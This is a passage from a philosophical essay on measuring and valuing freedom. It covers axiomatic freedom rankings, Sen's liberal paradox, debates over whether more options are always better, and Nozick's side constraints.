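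The proof can't settle whether they blamed the right axiom, because it shows only that anyone who accepts all three must accept counting. Amartya Sen thought the real mistake was to leave out what people want. That points to the no-choice axiom, since being able to take only a job you love doesn't seem equivalent to being able to take only a job you hate. Carter (2004) argues that part of the dispute comes from confusing freedom with freedom of choice. A woman whose government lets her only attend church has no more choice than one whose government lets her only stay in a cell, but it is much less obvious that the two are equally free.

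### Adding diversity

One repair is to place the options in a space, with similar options close together, and look at how much of the space they span. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing the ranges of sets. A set's range is its convex hull, which on a flat map is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, states the rule that an option adds freedom if it lies outside the hull and adds none if it lies inside.

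This separates a train from a second car, but it gives no weight to options in the middle of a range. Van Hees tests it on political opinions, numbered from 0 on the far left to 10 on the far right. A regime that permits only 0 and 10 would allow as much freedom of speech as one that permits everything from 0 to 10. It would allow more than one that permits everything from 0 to 9, which is roughly the position of Western countries that ban only the extreme right. Klemisch-Ahlert accepted the first result, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on the extreme opinions people may express. That seems hard to believe of a country where nobody may express a moderate opinion. She also studied rules that combine range with counting, which would rank the full spectrum above the two extremes.

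Pattanaik and Xu proposed their own repair in 2000. They assumed that any two options are either similar or not, sorted each set into as few groups of similar options as possible, and counted the groups. In the travel example, the two cars form one group, while the train and the red car form two, so the rule correctly ranks the train and the red car above the two cars. But the blue car and the red car together now offer no more freedom than the blue car alone, which violates the some-choice axiom. The rule also ignores degrees of difference. Van Hees points out that a blue train and a red bus would offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

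Van Hees used distances instead of a yes-or-no judgement. He rewrote independence so that when two sets tie, a new option adds more to the set it is further from. If one set is ahead, it stays ahead as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other. He first tried measuring the distance between an option and a set as the distance to the nearest option in the set.

It fails even for something as simple as holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks. By the no-choice axiom, {1} ~ {4}. Then:

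- Add the three-week holiday to both sets. It is two weeks away from 1 and only one week away from 4, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}.
- Add the two-week holiday to both. Its nearest neighbour is a week away in each set, so the leader stays ahead and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
- Now start again from {1} ~ {4} and add the two-week holiday first. This time it is further from 4, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}.
- Add the three-week holiday. Its nearest neighbour is a week away in each set, so {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

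The second and fourth lines contradict each other. The result depends on the order in which the options are added, which shouldn't matter. Van Hees derives similar contradictions from the distance to the furthest option and from a weighted mixture of the distances to the nearest and furthest options.

Adding up the distances to *every* option in the set does produce a consistent ranking, but it can give a higher score to a near-duplicate than to a more distinct option. If someone can already take a 10-day or a 20-day holiday, a 15-day holiday is 5 days from each and adds 10 to the total. A 9-day holiday is almost the same as the 10-day one, but it adds 12 because it is 1 day from the first and 11 from the second. When van Hees added an axiom to rule this out, the contradictions returned.

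He did not conclude that nobody can measure diversity. Other economists had already found consistent measures by using weaker versions of independence, or by counting the attributes that a set's options have. But these methods all need someone to supply the distances or the attributes. That person has to decide, for example, that a vehicle's colour matters less than whether it runs on rails, and it is hard to see how to do that without some view about what people want from transport. Carter's grid avoids the problem by measuring physical extent, but it produces the odd results described earlier.

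### Adding the person's own preferences

Sen argued in 1991 that a ranking of a person's freedom has to draw on that person's preferences. The simplest way is to judge a set of options by the one the person likes best. Economists call this the indirect utility ranking. It replaces the no-choice axiom with the rule that {x} ≿ {y} exactly when the person likes x at least as much as y.

Judging a set only by its best option overcorrects. Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. By this standard, Jill loses nothing when her society closes every other occupation to her. Most people who value freedom would say she has lost a lot, even if she would have become an engineer anyway.

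Foster therefore goes through ways of combining quality and quantity. One is to rank sets by their best option and use the number of options to break ties, and another is to do the reverse. The first method counts one excellent job as more freedom than two mediocre ones, and the second counts it as less. A compromise that averages the two scores can violate even the weak half of independence. Suppose set A has 3 options and its best one scores 7 for quality, while set B has 4 options and its best one scores 5. A ranks higher, with an average of 5 against 4.5. Adding an option that scores 8 to both sets raises A's average to 6 and B's to 6.5, which reverses the ranking.

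The most cautious method ranks one set of options above another only if the first does at least as well on both quality and quantity, and better on one. This method never reverses in this way, but it can't compare one excellent job with two mediocre ones.

All of these methods inherit the problem of the contented slave, since they judge the quality of options by what Jill wants. In one of Foster's variations, a village chieftain pressures her until she prefers teaching. If teaching was always open to her and engineering wasn't, her set of options becomes better by her own preferences as soon as the pressure works. Foster treats such pressure as a flaw in the *process* of choosing, which a ranking of opportunities isn't meant to measure. It is reasonable for an economist to separate the two, but a government that maximised only the opportunity score would have a reason to pressure people into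 preferring the options they already have.

### Adding the preferences of reasonable people

In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu tried to keep preferences while removing this dependence on one person's tastes. They proposed considering every preference a reasonable person might have, and counting an option towards freedom only if at least one of those preferences would rank it best. Engineering then counts towards Jill's freedom however she feels about it after talking to the chieftain. An identical job at half the pay doesn't count, because no reasonable person would take it.

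The approach is less helpful with the cars, because some reasonable people do prefer red cars to blue ones and to trains, so the red car can still count in full. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu call an option "essential" in a set if removing it would reduce freedom. To compare A with B, they combine the two sets, find the essential options in the combined set, and see which of A and B contains more of them. They derive this rule from information about reasonable preferences, and acknowledge that it ignores similarity.

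They also show that the rule can go round in a circle. Suppose that a factory offers a morning shift, an afternoon shift and a night shift, and that each suits some reasonable people best. A second factory offers the same work at double the pay and lets workers choose their own hours. Nursing and farming each appeal to some people more than any factory job does. The comparisons are:

| First set | Second set | Essential options in each | More freedom |
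|---|---|---|---|
| three shifts | nursing and farming | 3 and 2 | three shifts |
| nursing and farming | flexible job | 2 and 1 | nursing and farming |
| flexible job | three shifts | 1 and 0 | flexible job |

In the last row the three shifts score zero, because no reasonable person would work any of them with the flexible job available. The rule therefore ranks the three shifts above nursing and farming, nursing and farming above the flexible job, and the flexible job above the three shifts. Numbers assigned to the sets can't represent this ranking, because one number would have to be greater than itself. One of the rules that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 1998 differs from this one in general but produces the same cycle here.

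Foster describes a ranking that never goes in a circle. A offers at least as much freedom as B only if, under every reasonable preference, something in A is at least as good as the best thing in B. The flexible job then offers more freedom than the three shifts, since everyone would rather have it. But neither can be compared with nursing and farming, because people reasonably disagree about which is better. An official using this ranking would have no answer in most of the cases where people actually argue about freedom.

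Someone must also decide which preferences are reasonable. The measure will partly reflect that person's views, so Carter's complaint about weighting freedoms by importance applies again. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, raises a problem even for people who agree on which preferences are reasonable. He argues for five conditions that ought to hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. One is that this value doesn't increase when we add an option that every rational person must rank below the existing ones. Each condition looks plausible alone, but together they lead to a paradox.

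### Sugden's case against measuring opportunity

In an early paper, *Measuring Opportunity*, the economist Robert Sugden argued for measuring people's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general, rather than the preferences they actually have. But in *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, Sugden (2003) argued that opportunity is valuable and that it cannot be measured.

John Stuart Mill valued liberty partly because it allows what he called "individuality", in which people work out their own ways of living, including ways nobody has tried before. If opportunity is valuable for this reason, its value depends on preferences people have not yet formed. A measure based on potential preferences, however, requires a list of them in advance. A short list of respectable preferences would leave out the eccentrics who most need the opportunity. A list of every logically possible preference would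 include them, but then every option is best under some preference on it, and Foster shows that one natural way of turning such a list into a complete ranking leads back to counting options.

In *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, Sugden (2010) extends the criticism to any measure based on a person's opportunity set. Such measures miss the open-ended side of opportunity, which he thinks liberals should value. For example, a market stall gives its owner the chance to sell whatever she and her customers later think of, and nobody could list those options today. He proposes an account of opportunity that doesn't require specifying the sets, and suggests discussing fair distribution in terms of real income instead.

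Sugden's argument is philosophical and not a theorem, and someone could object that an incomplete list is good enough, since economists measure real income without listing every future product. That analogy is limited, because prices give economists a common unit for existing products, and there is no comparable way to measure how many future ways of life a new option makes possible. Sugden's argument also doesn't affect the easiest comparisons, such as judging a reform that adds some options and removes none.

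### The Prude, the Lewd and the novel

So far the theorems have concerned one person's options. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, asked whether a society that ranks outcomes by what its members want can guarantee them even a little control over their own lives. He had in mind matters like the colour of your walls, or whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Society should leave these to you even if most of your neighbours have strong views about them.

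He required a rule for ranking social outcomes to meet these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever preferences people have.
- **Unanimity** (the weak Pareto principle, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto): if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **Minimal liberty:** at least two people each have the say over at least one pair of outcomes. If such a person prefers x to y, society ranks x above y, and if the person prefers y to x, society ranks y above x.
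- **No cycles:** the social ranking never goes in a circle, so there is always an outcome that nothing else beats.

No rule can meet all four. Sen's illustration involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's once-banned novel, and two people he calls Prude and Lewd. The three possible outcomes are that Prude reads the book (p), that Lewd reads it (l), and that nobody does (n).

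Prude would most like nobody to read the book (n), but he would rather read it himself (p) than let Lewd enjoy it (l), so his order is n, p, l. Lewd would most like Prude to be forced to read it, and he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so his order is p, l, n.

Prude has the say over whether he reads the book or nobody does, and he prefers nobody, so society ranks n above p. Lewd has the say over whether he reads it or nobody does, and he prefers to read it, so society ranks l above n. Both of them prefer p to l, so by unanimity society ranks p above l. The social ranking is

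p ≻ l ≻ n ≻ p

where ≻ now means "society ranks above". Whichever outcome society picks, the conditions rank another one above it.

The result doesn't depend on anything special about novels. Suppose Ann decides between w and x, and Bob decides between y and z, with all four outcomes different. Ann ranks them z, w, x, y from best to worst, and Bob ranks them x, y, z, w. Then w beats x because of Ann, x beats y because both agree, y beats z because of Bob, and z beats w because both agree, which is again a circle. If the two people's pairs share one outcome, a case like Prude and Lewd produces a circle. If both decide between the same two outcomes, any disagreement about them produces one.

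Unanimity looks like the least controversial of the conditions, and every ordinary way of maximising welfare satisfies it. Suppose a planner gives an outcome 3 points for each person who ranks it first, 2 for each who ranks it second and 1 for each who ranks it last. Then p scores 5, n scores 4 and l scores 3, so the planner makes Prude read the book. Other ways of scoring could lead the planner to choose n, but none could lead to l, because both people prefer p to l. But if each person decides for themselves, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, which is outcome l.

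A planner who maximised the number of options people have could avoid this particular conflict, since Prude's views about Lewd's reading don't affect how many options either of them has. But the planner would have to accept an outcome even though both of them prefer another one.

Redefining liberty doesn't necessarily remove its conflict with welfare. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that the republican idea of freedom as non-domination has almost the same formal structure as Sen's condition. Republicans want people to control certain matters whatever anyone else wants, and Sen's condition requires this for at least two people. The republican idea therefore faces a version of the same paradox. Mapping Ignorance reports a later proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can also arise when people describe and understand the same events differently.

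Like the counting theorem, Sen's proof shows that a set of assumptions can't all be true, but not which one is false. Sen took it as a reason for liberals to doubt unanimity, though an economist who was sure of unanimity could use it against rights. Choosing between them requires a moral argument, and most replies to Sen are attempts to supply one.

### Waiving rights by contract

Many economists' first reaction is that Prude and Lewd should make a deal. Lewd gives up the book if Prude agrees to read it, and both prefer the result to l. The philosopher Allan Gibbard developed an early version of this idea in 1974. On this view, having a right includes being able to trade it away, so the deal respects both men's liberty and satisfies unanimity.

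The deal would be hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather throw it away than read it, so somebody would have to watch him read it and perhaps test him on it, which is an odd thing to do in the name of a liberal principle.

A more important limit is that the contract reply depends on an actual agreement. It shows how free people might escape an outcome they both dislike, but Prude might refuse to make a deal about his reading. Even though he prefers p to l, he may think what Lewd reads is none of his business. If he refuses, the planner can't make him read the book on the grounds that he would have benefited from agreeing.

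### Discounting nosy preferences

Prude prefers p to l only because he doesn't want Lewd to enjoy the book. If each considered only his own reading, Prude would rather not read it and Lewd would rather read it. So if society ignores preferences about other people's private lives, the unanimous preference for p disappears, and society chooses l.

This answer is attractive to a liberal, and it explains what is wrong with the planner's sum, which counted Lewd's wish to see Prude squirm as a reason to make Prude squirm. But the answer requires giving up unanimity as a general principle, because Prude and Lewd both prefer p. It also requires a test for nosiness. A mother's wish that her adult son would stop taking heroin is a preference about someone else's life, but few people would class it with a wish to control the colour of his walls. An official could ignore her wish when deciding what the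 son may do but still count it when deciding how much to spend on treatment. Whether to count the preference would then depend on how the official uses it rather than on what it is about.

### Rights as permitted moves

Some critics think Sen described rights wrongly. Robert Nozick suggested in 1974 that rights do not rank outcomes. They leave certain matters to particular people, and society can rank whatever is left. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) developed an alternative to Sen's condition that uses a "game form", which lists the moves open to each person and the outcome of every combination of moves. On this approach, a person has a right if he is permitted certain moves, whatever the outcome.

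An example that goes back to Gibbard shows why this might be an improvement. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt. One wants to match the other, and the other wants to be different. Suppose that each has the say, in Sen's sense, over every pair of outcomes that differ only in the colour of his own shirt. Write the conformist's colour first. He ranks white-white above blue-white, and blue-blue above white-blue. The nonconformist ranks blue-white above blue-blue, and white-blue above white-white. Put together, this gives

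white-white ≻ blue-white ≻ blue-blue ≻ white-blue ≻ white-white

which is a circle even without the unanimity condition. It seems absurd to conclude that two people can't both have the right to choose their shirts. They can each open the wardrobe and put one on. One of them will be disappointed, but neither has had his rights violated.

Treating rights as permitted moves removes the contradiction about shirts, but not the conflict with welfare. If Prude may refuse the book and Lewd may read it, they will probably end up at l, which both like less than p, though nobody now has to say that society ranks l above p. Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996), in *Individual Rights and Social Evaluations*, also let people have preferences about outcomes together with the procedures that lead to them. Prude and Lewd might then both prefer reaching l by their own choices to having an official impose p. In that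 case unanimity supports their rights; otherwise the conflict remains.

Sen replied that somebody still has to decide which moves to permit. Putting on a blue shirt is an easy case, but lighting a cigarette in a shared office is harder, because whether people should have the right to do it depends on how the smoke affects everyone else in the room. A society can define rights without mentioning outcomes, but it will often have to consider outcomes when deciding which rights to define.

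## Whether more freedom is always better

Suppose an official had a measure of freedom that everyone accepted, and a new policy would raise one woman's score from 50 to 60 without affecting anyone else. The official would still have to decide whether the extra 10 points do her any good. Some cases cast doubt on the common assumption that more freedom does a person good, and even on the weaker assumption that it can't hurt.

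### Carter's argument from ignorance

Ian Carter thinks that extra freedom normally does people good, because it has non-specific value as well as the value of the particular things it allows them to do. His main argument for non-specific value is that people misjudge what is good for them and don't know what they will want in ten years. If they knew these things, they would need only the options they were going to use. Since they don't, freedom in general is useful to them as a means to ends they can't yet identify, just as money is useful to someone who hasn't decided what to buy.

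One argument suggests that extra freedom becomes less valuable as people get more of it. Suppose Nadia is leaving school, and each type of job has a 1 in 10 chance of suiting her, independently of the others. If ten types are open to her, the chance that at least one suits her is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. With twenty it is 88 per cent and with thirty it is 96 per cent, so the first ten types add 65 percentage points and the third ten add only 8.

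Carter's own claim has a limit too. He holds that more freedom is better other things being equal, and up to a high level.

### Two communists and three lives

In *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, Pellegrino (2014) argues that freedom is important but has no value of its own. He begins with a case that seems to support Carter. Vasilij lives in Moscow in the 1970s, agrees with the Party about everything and is perfectly happy. Rose lives in New York, spends her free time campaigning for communism and is just as happy. Vasilij's only option is to be a communist, while Rose also has nine others, which Pellegrino stipulates are neither good nor bad. Many people would judge that Rose has the better life. Since what she does is no more valuable than what Vasilij does, the difference seems to come from her freedom.

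Pellegrino's second case points the other way. Ludwig is a gifted pianist whose family started him on the piano before he understood what it was, and he has never been able to imagine another life. Franz, the son of poor peasants, discovered the violin late, chose it freely and became an acclaimed performer, though he is less gifted than Ludwig. Wolfgang freely chose a series of bizarre ventures, failed at all of them and lives on welfare. Pellegrino thinks the most plausible ranking is Franz, Ludwig, Wolfgang. He argues that anyone who values freedom as such must rank Wolfgang level with Franz and above Ludwig.

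It isn't clear, though, that Ludwig is less free than Wolfgang. Nobody is stopping him from giving up the piano and training as a baker. Carter uses the market value of people's possessions and skills as a rough guide to their freedom, and by that standard a gifted pianist is probably much freer than a man on welfare. Ludwig lacks a life he has chosen for himself, which is a matter of autonomy more than of negative liberty.

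### Enough worthless options

In his more general argument, Pellegrino considers sets of options in which one option, c, is valuable and the rest are worthless (neither good nor bad). He gives only rankings, but invented numbers make them easier to compare. Suppose c is worth 10 points, and every option, including c, adds 1 point of non-specific value.

| Set | Freedom only | Freedom plus c | Freedom as a multiplier |
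|---|---|---|---|
| c and nine worthless options | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| c and one worthless option | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| c alone | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| four worthless options | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| two worthless options | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The "freedom only" column gives the ranking that Pellegrino attributes to people who believe in non-specific value. It ranks four worthless options above a set containing c, and he objects that the value of c has no influence on it. But in his interview with Costella, Carter says that both kinds of value matter, so Carter's view is closer to the "freedom plus c" column, which ranks c alone above both of the worthless sets.

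Adding the two values only partly solves the problem. Twelve worthless options would score 12, more than the 11 for c alone. If c were worth a million, a million and two worthless options would outrank it. Pellegrino calls this the "liberal repugnant conclusion": for any set with something valuable in it, some larger set of worthless options is better. The name refers to Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

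The phrase "other things being equal", which is part of Carter's limit, gives him a partial answer. He has to accept that c with some worthless options is better than c alone, but not that c is worth giving up for worthless options, however many there are, because then other things wouldn't be equal. This is less help to a maximiser, whose policies usually close some options and open others. A maximiser has to say how many worthless options would make up for losing c.

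The other part of the limit, "up to a high level", helps only if the level isn't too high. Suppose that freedom as such can never contribute more than 8 points. Then no pile of worthless options can outrank c alone. But an option worth only 5 points scores 6 by itself, and seven worthless options score 7. A ceiling therefore stops worthless options from outranking only very valuable ones, and the higher the ceiling, the more valuable an option must be to avoid being outranked.

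Carter's best reply is probably the argument from ignorance. Pellegrino stipulates that the other options are worthless, and if we knew this for certain, they would be no use as insurance against a mistake. But if Carter makes this reply, he can't also use the example of the two communists, Rose and Vasilij. Rose's nine extra options are worthless by the same stipulation, so if her life is better than Vasilij's, ignorance can't be the reason.

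### Freedom as an enabler

Pellegrino thinks freedom affects the value of other things without adding any value of its own. He compares it to a kind of joke between friends, which improves a friendship but can be worthless or even nasty when told to a stranger. He also describes a man, Dick, who always knows the right thing to do, does the opposite and enjoys it. Pleasure is usually good, but Dick's seems to make his wrongdoing worse. If we simply added up good and bad features, we would have to count his pleasure as a point in the situation's favour.

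On this view, freedom makes a good choice better, which is why Rose's life is better than Vasilij's. It adds no value to trivial choices and makes bad ones worse. Pellegrino thinks Wolfgang's life is the worst of the three partly because he wasted it freely.

The "freedom as a multiplier" column shows one way to quantify this, multiplying the value of c by 1 if there is no alternative, by 1.5 if there are two options and by 2 if there are ten. A set of worthless options scores zero however large it is, which avoids the repugnant conclusion.

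Pellegrino is inconsistent about cases where someone has no alternative. At one point he ranks having only c above having any number of worthless options, as the multiplier does, but later he ranks them equally. They would be equal if freedom were strictly necessary for c to have any value. That is hard to believe, because Ludwig's music would then be as pointless as Wolfgang's failures. The multiplier is more plausible, but it preserves much of what Carter wanted, since more freedom still makes a person's life better as long as she has something worthwhile to do.

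The disagreement between Carter and Pellegrino affects what a government would need to know. Under Carter's view, officials can increase people's freedom without deciding which ways of life are good. Under Pellegrino's, extra freedom helps people who will use it well but makes things worse when people use it to do wrong, so officials would have to predict who will use it well. Carter's reason for valuing freedom was that nobody can make such judgements reliably.

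### Why the options people reject might matter

Pellegrino and Carter both prefer having option c alongside nine worthless options to having c alone. This preference needs explaining, since Rose was never going to choose any of the nine.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka's explanation is that it is good in itself for people to affect the world and determine facts about it. Someone who chooses the best of ten options makes it true that she does that thing and that she doesn't do the other nine. Gustafsson quotes him as saying that she is able "to say no nine times". Vasilij can't reject anything, so he is responsible for fewer facts.

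Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss lets her keep her present salary or choose any lower one, with no pressure to accept a cut. She can now refuse many pay cuts, but it is hard to see what good this does her. Hurka discusses the objection that trivial options add little, meaning options with no bearing on goals that structure days or years of a person's life. Gustafsson points out that a large pay cut would affect her life a great deal, so it is trivial only in the sense that she obviously shouldn't take it.

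This disagreement matters because it decides whether freedom of choice can be valuable for its own sake. Gustafsson's paradox uses three options: buying insurance, going without it, and getting the same insurance free. Suppose that freedom of choice has value in itself. Then:

- Being able to buy the insurance or go without it offers better freedom of choice than having to buy it, because rational people disagree about whether it is worth the money.
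- Being able to buy it, go without it or get it free is at least as good as being able to buy it or go without it, because the new option takes nothing away.
- Being able to buy it, go without it or get it free is no better than having to take it free, because no rational person would choose either of the other two.

It follows that having to take free insurance offers better freedom of choice than having to buy it. But neither position offers any choice, so neither can offer better freedom of choice than the other. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice isn't valuable for its own sake. Hurka can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the third step, but then he has to accept that the pay cuts are worth something.

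The paradox weakens the idea that every extra option must have some value simply because it is an option. It does not affect Carter's argument from ignorance, since Gustafsson agrees that freedom of choice is often useful as a means.

### An adequate range of worthwhile options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, not the largest possible one. He gives the example of a man trapped in a pit with enough food and water to survive. The man can choose when to eat and which side to sleep on, but he can't choose anything that would shape his life. More choices of the same kind wouldn't help, even though a formula that counts actions might give him a high score.

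Under Raz's test, a person's options are adequate if they allow her to exercise the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use, and also to leave any of them undeveloped. These include drives to move around, stimulate the senses, engage the imagination and affections, and occupy the mind. Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good, so a person's options need not include immoral ones. On this view, a city that closed its last dog-fighting ring would not deprive anyone of valuable autonomy.

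Steven Wall's more recent paper, *Autonomy and Options*, examines what range of options is best for a person. Wall treats autonomy as one part of a good life. He first considers the proposal that people should have as many and as varied options as possible, and gives two reasons to reject it.

One reason more freedom may not always be better is that people have an interest in being able to close off their own options. A couple who marry on equal terms limit what each can do later, and someone who had to keep as many options as possible open at every moment could never make such a commitment. The other reason is that some options are so enticing that they lead people away from their own plans. Wall's extreme case is the song of the Sirens, which no sailor can resist. A recovering gambler might be better able to live as he wants if there is no casino on his street.

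But Wall isn't satisfied with an adequate range either. He doubts that Raz's test is demanding enough, because the Old Order Amish seem to pass it. Their community gives its members plenty of opportunities to exercise their bodies, affections and minds, yet Wall thinks it surely doesn't support autonomy. He also argues that adequacy is the wrong target. If Henry already has an adequate range and someone could give him another option that would interest him, concern for his autonomy is still a reason to provide it, though other considerations, such as the cost, might outweigh that reason. Wall therefore thinks we should ask which set of options is best for a person.

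Whether having more options is better for someone depends on their history. Wall imagines a man who has built his life around a family farm when market pressures drive such farms out of business. He can still choose from many occupations, and the same economic change may have added more. But he has lost what Wall calls a "vital option", one he needs to carry on with the life he has chosen. Since different people have different vital options, and preserving old ways of life can hinder new ones, Wall doubts that any society can give all its members an adequate range of options. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to secure enough freedom for everybody by guaranteeing a standard list of options.

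Wall also disagrees with Raz about immoral options. He borrows Bernard Williams's semi-fictional version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall accepts that this is wrong and that Gauguin has no claim on anybody to let him do it. He still thinks Gauguin's autonomy benefits from having the option, because Gauguin is pursuing something good in a bad way. But Wall thinks a person who already has many good options generally gains nothing from extra worthless ones.

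### The costs of having a choice

In the examples so far, an extra option does harm only when it tempts someone into a bad choice. Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin) argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) that options can have drawbacks even for people who choose well.

Having more options can be a disadvantage, most simply because deciding takes effort. A retired teacher who has to pick one of sixty pension plans must spend time comparing them or pay someone to do it, and she may worry afterwards that she picked the wrong one. Psychologists have run experiments on whether having many options puts people off choosing at all. More options can also bring more responsibility. Before prenatal testing existed, nobody could blame parents for having a child with a genetic condition. Once a test is available, other people may hold them responsible whether they take it or not. This creates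 pressure to conform, because parents who know they will be judged have a reason to make the decision their neighbours approve of.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an option can weaken a negotiator. Suppose that a firm pays its workers £100 a day and would like to pay £90. If the union's leader has no authority to accept a cut, the firm will keep paying £100 to avoid a strike. If the members give him that authority, the firm will hold out for £90. A strike would leave the workers with the equivalent of £80 a day, so he is right to accept the cut, but the workers end up £10 a day worse off than if he had lacked the authority to accept it.

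J. David Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die*, reports a similar example from Dworkin. A night cashier in a convenience store is better off if he can't open the safe. If he could, robbers would choose his store because they could expect him to make the right decision at gunpoint and open it.

Velleman argues that a new option can leave someone worse off even when she has no opponent. If you invite a colleague to dinner, she can accept or refuse, but she can no longer be absent simply because nobody asked her. She might prefer accepting to refusing and still wish you hadn't invited her. Asking first whether she would like an invitation usually puts her in the same position.

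He applies this to euthanasia, and assumes for the sake of argument that patients never make mistakes about whether to choose it. Even so, a patient with a recognised right to die can no longer stay alive by default. Other people may see her survival as her own decision and expect her to justify it. If her relatives are paying for her care, she may reasonably suspect that they are thinking about the cost, even if they say nothing. If she values their company and respect above everything else she has left, and believes she will lose both by refusing to die, then dying could become her best option, even though she would have been better off if nobody had offered it.

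Velleman compares this to legalising duels in a society obsessed with honour. A man who can't legally fight loses no honour by declining a duel, but if duelling is legal, he may have to fight to keep his reputation.

Velleman believes that some people are morally entitled to help to die, but that the law should not make this a general right. He shows that having the option can harm even people who choose well, but not how many patients would feel pressured by it, or how their losses compare with the suffering of patients who want to die and can't. Both questions are partly empirical, and the answers could differ between a country where the state pays for long-term care and one where families do.

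### Whether these cases involve more freedom

A defender of maximising can question whether the people in these examples have more freedom overall. The cashier gains the option of opening the safe, but once a robber arrives, he can no longer both keep it shut and stay alive. The union leader gains the option of accepting a cut but can no longer keep £100 a day without a strike. Carter's measure counts such combinations and allows for probabilities, so it could show a net loss of freedom in both cases.

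The dinner invitation is harder to handle this way. Before the invitation, the only possible outcome was being absent without having been asked. Afterwards the possible outcomes are coming and refusing, and neither is the original one. Velleman makes this point himself, so his case is compatible with the principle that adding an option never makes things worse as long as all the old ones remain. But the maximiser can't rely on this reply too often. If not having been asked counts as part of an outcome, practically every new option removes an old one, and the principle hardly ever applies. The invitation has also replaced one outcome with two, so a plain count of outcomes still goes up.

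### Enough freedom or as much as possible

Choosing takes effort, which is a good reason not to maximise the number of options. Suppose that finding a suitable job is worth 100 points to Nadia, and that the effort of looking into each type of job subtracts 1 point. If she has to look into every type she is offered, the twenty-second raises her expected benefit by about 1.09 points, which just justifies the effort, but the twenty-third adds only about 0.98. A careers adviser who cares about Nadia should therefore stop at 22. An AI assistant deciding how many suggestions to show a user faces a similar calculation.

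But someone can accept all this and still be a maximiser, if they aim to maximise the value of Nadia's freedom minus its drawbacks. This differs from aiming for her to have enough freedom. If a good website meant that looking into each job took away only half a point, the best number of jobs would rise to 29. An adviser who only wanted Nadia to have enough, and who thought 22 was enough, would have no reason to add the other seven.

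The maximiser can also adjust the measure to deal with most of the other cases. Giving more weight to worthwhile options accounts for the man in the pit, and giving vital options a very high weight would account for the farmer's loss. Measuring freedom over a whole life, which is how Wall thinks we should judge autonomy, allows for marriage and other commitments.

Each adjustment makes the figure more sensible but less like a measure of freedom. Whoever calculates it has to know which options are worthwhile, which are vital to whom, and how much each person minds being responsible for a decision. Carter's objection to weighting freedoms by their importance applies here too. The adjusted figure also loses much of the benefit of his argument from ignorance, because an official who knows enough to set these weights correctly has little need to leave people with options that seem useless.

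Aiming for enough freedom requires less knowledge than aiming for the most. An official can see that the man in the pit has too few worthwhile options without deciding whether a twenty-third job is worth the trouble, or how many trivial choices would make up for losing an important one. Raz admitted that deciding how much is adequate is "an enormously difficult problem", and the farmer's case shows that the answer varies from person to person. Still, officials can often recognise a serious shortage even when they can't identify the best set of options.

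Henry's extra option remains a problem for anyone who thinks that having enough options is *all* that matters. If it would interest him and wouldn't mislead him, expose him to pressure or burden anyone, there is no good reason to withhold it. The most defensible policy for a single person is probably to secure an adequate range of options first, then add worthwhile ones as long as they do more good than harm.

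## Whether freedom should be maximised across people or respected in each

Suppose a mob is about to seize five shopkeepers and hold them in a cellar for a month. Its leader, who hates a certain journalist, offers to call off the mob if the minister of justice jails the journalist for that month instead. All six people are innocent, nobody can otherwise stop the mob in time, and nobody else will ever learn of the bargain. The difficulties raised in earlier sections hardly matter here, because a month of confinement takes about as much freedom from each of the six, and none of them would be better off with less freedom. Five people will lose a month of freedom if the minister refuses the offer, and one will if she accepts.

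Someone who wants to promote freedom should tell her to accept. Many people think she must refuse. Philosophers call theories that agree with them deontological, meaning that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Such theories face a puzzle that Samuel Scheffler made famous as the "paradox of deontology". The summary accompanying *Chat With Richard Chappell*, an interview with a philosopher who sides with the promoters, presents the puzzle in terms of killing: if killing is so bad, it seems we should endorse one killing that prevents five.

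### Two ways to care about rights

Robert Nozick discussed a similar mob in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pointed out that a moral theory can include rights in two ways. The first is to treat violations of rights as bad and require everyone to keep the total as low as possible. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights", because it has the structure of utilitarianism but replaces happiness with rights. On this view, the minister should jail the journalist, since one violation is fewer than five.

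Alternatively, a theory can treat rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal. The minister may then reduce kidnapping by any means that doesn't violate someone's rights. As Essential Scholars (2022) explains Nozick's view, the journalist's right is just the counterpart of the constraint on everybody else. The shopkeepers have the same right, which the mob violates, but their right doesn't permit the minister to violate the journalist's.

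Nozick left open whether constraints still hold when breaking one is the only way to avert a catastrophe. A constraint that can be overridden in such cases still differs from a utilitarianism of rights, which would require jailing one person to save two.

### Separate persons

A person who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid more pain later, which makes sense because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. John Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were a single person who could accept a loss in one place for a larger gain in another. Nozick objected that there is no such person. If the minister jails the journalist, he loses his freedom and other people gain. In Nozick's view, she is only using him for their benefit.

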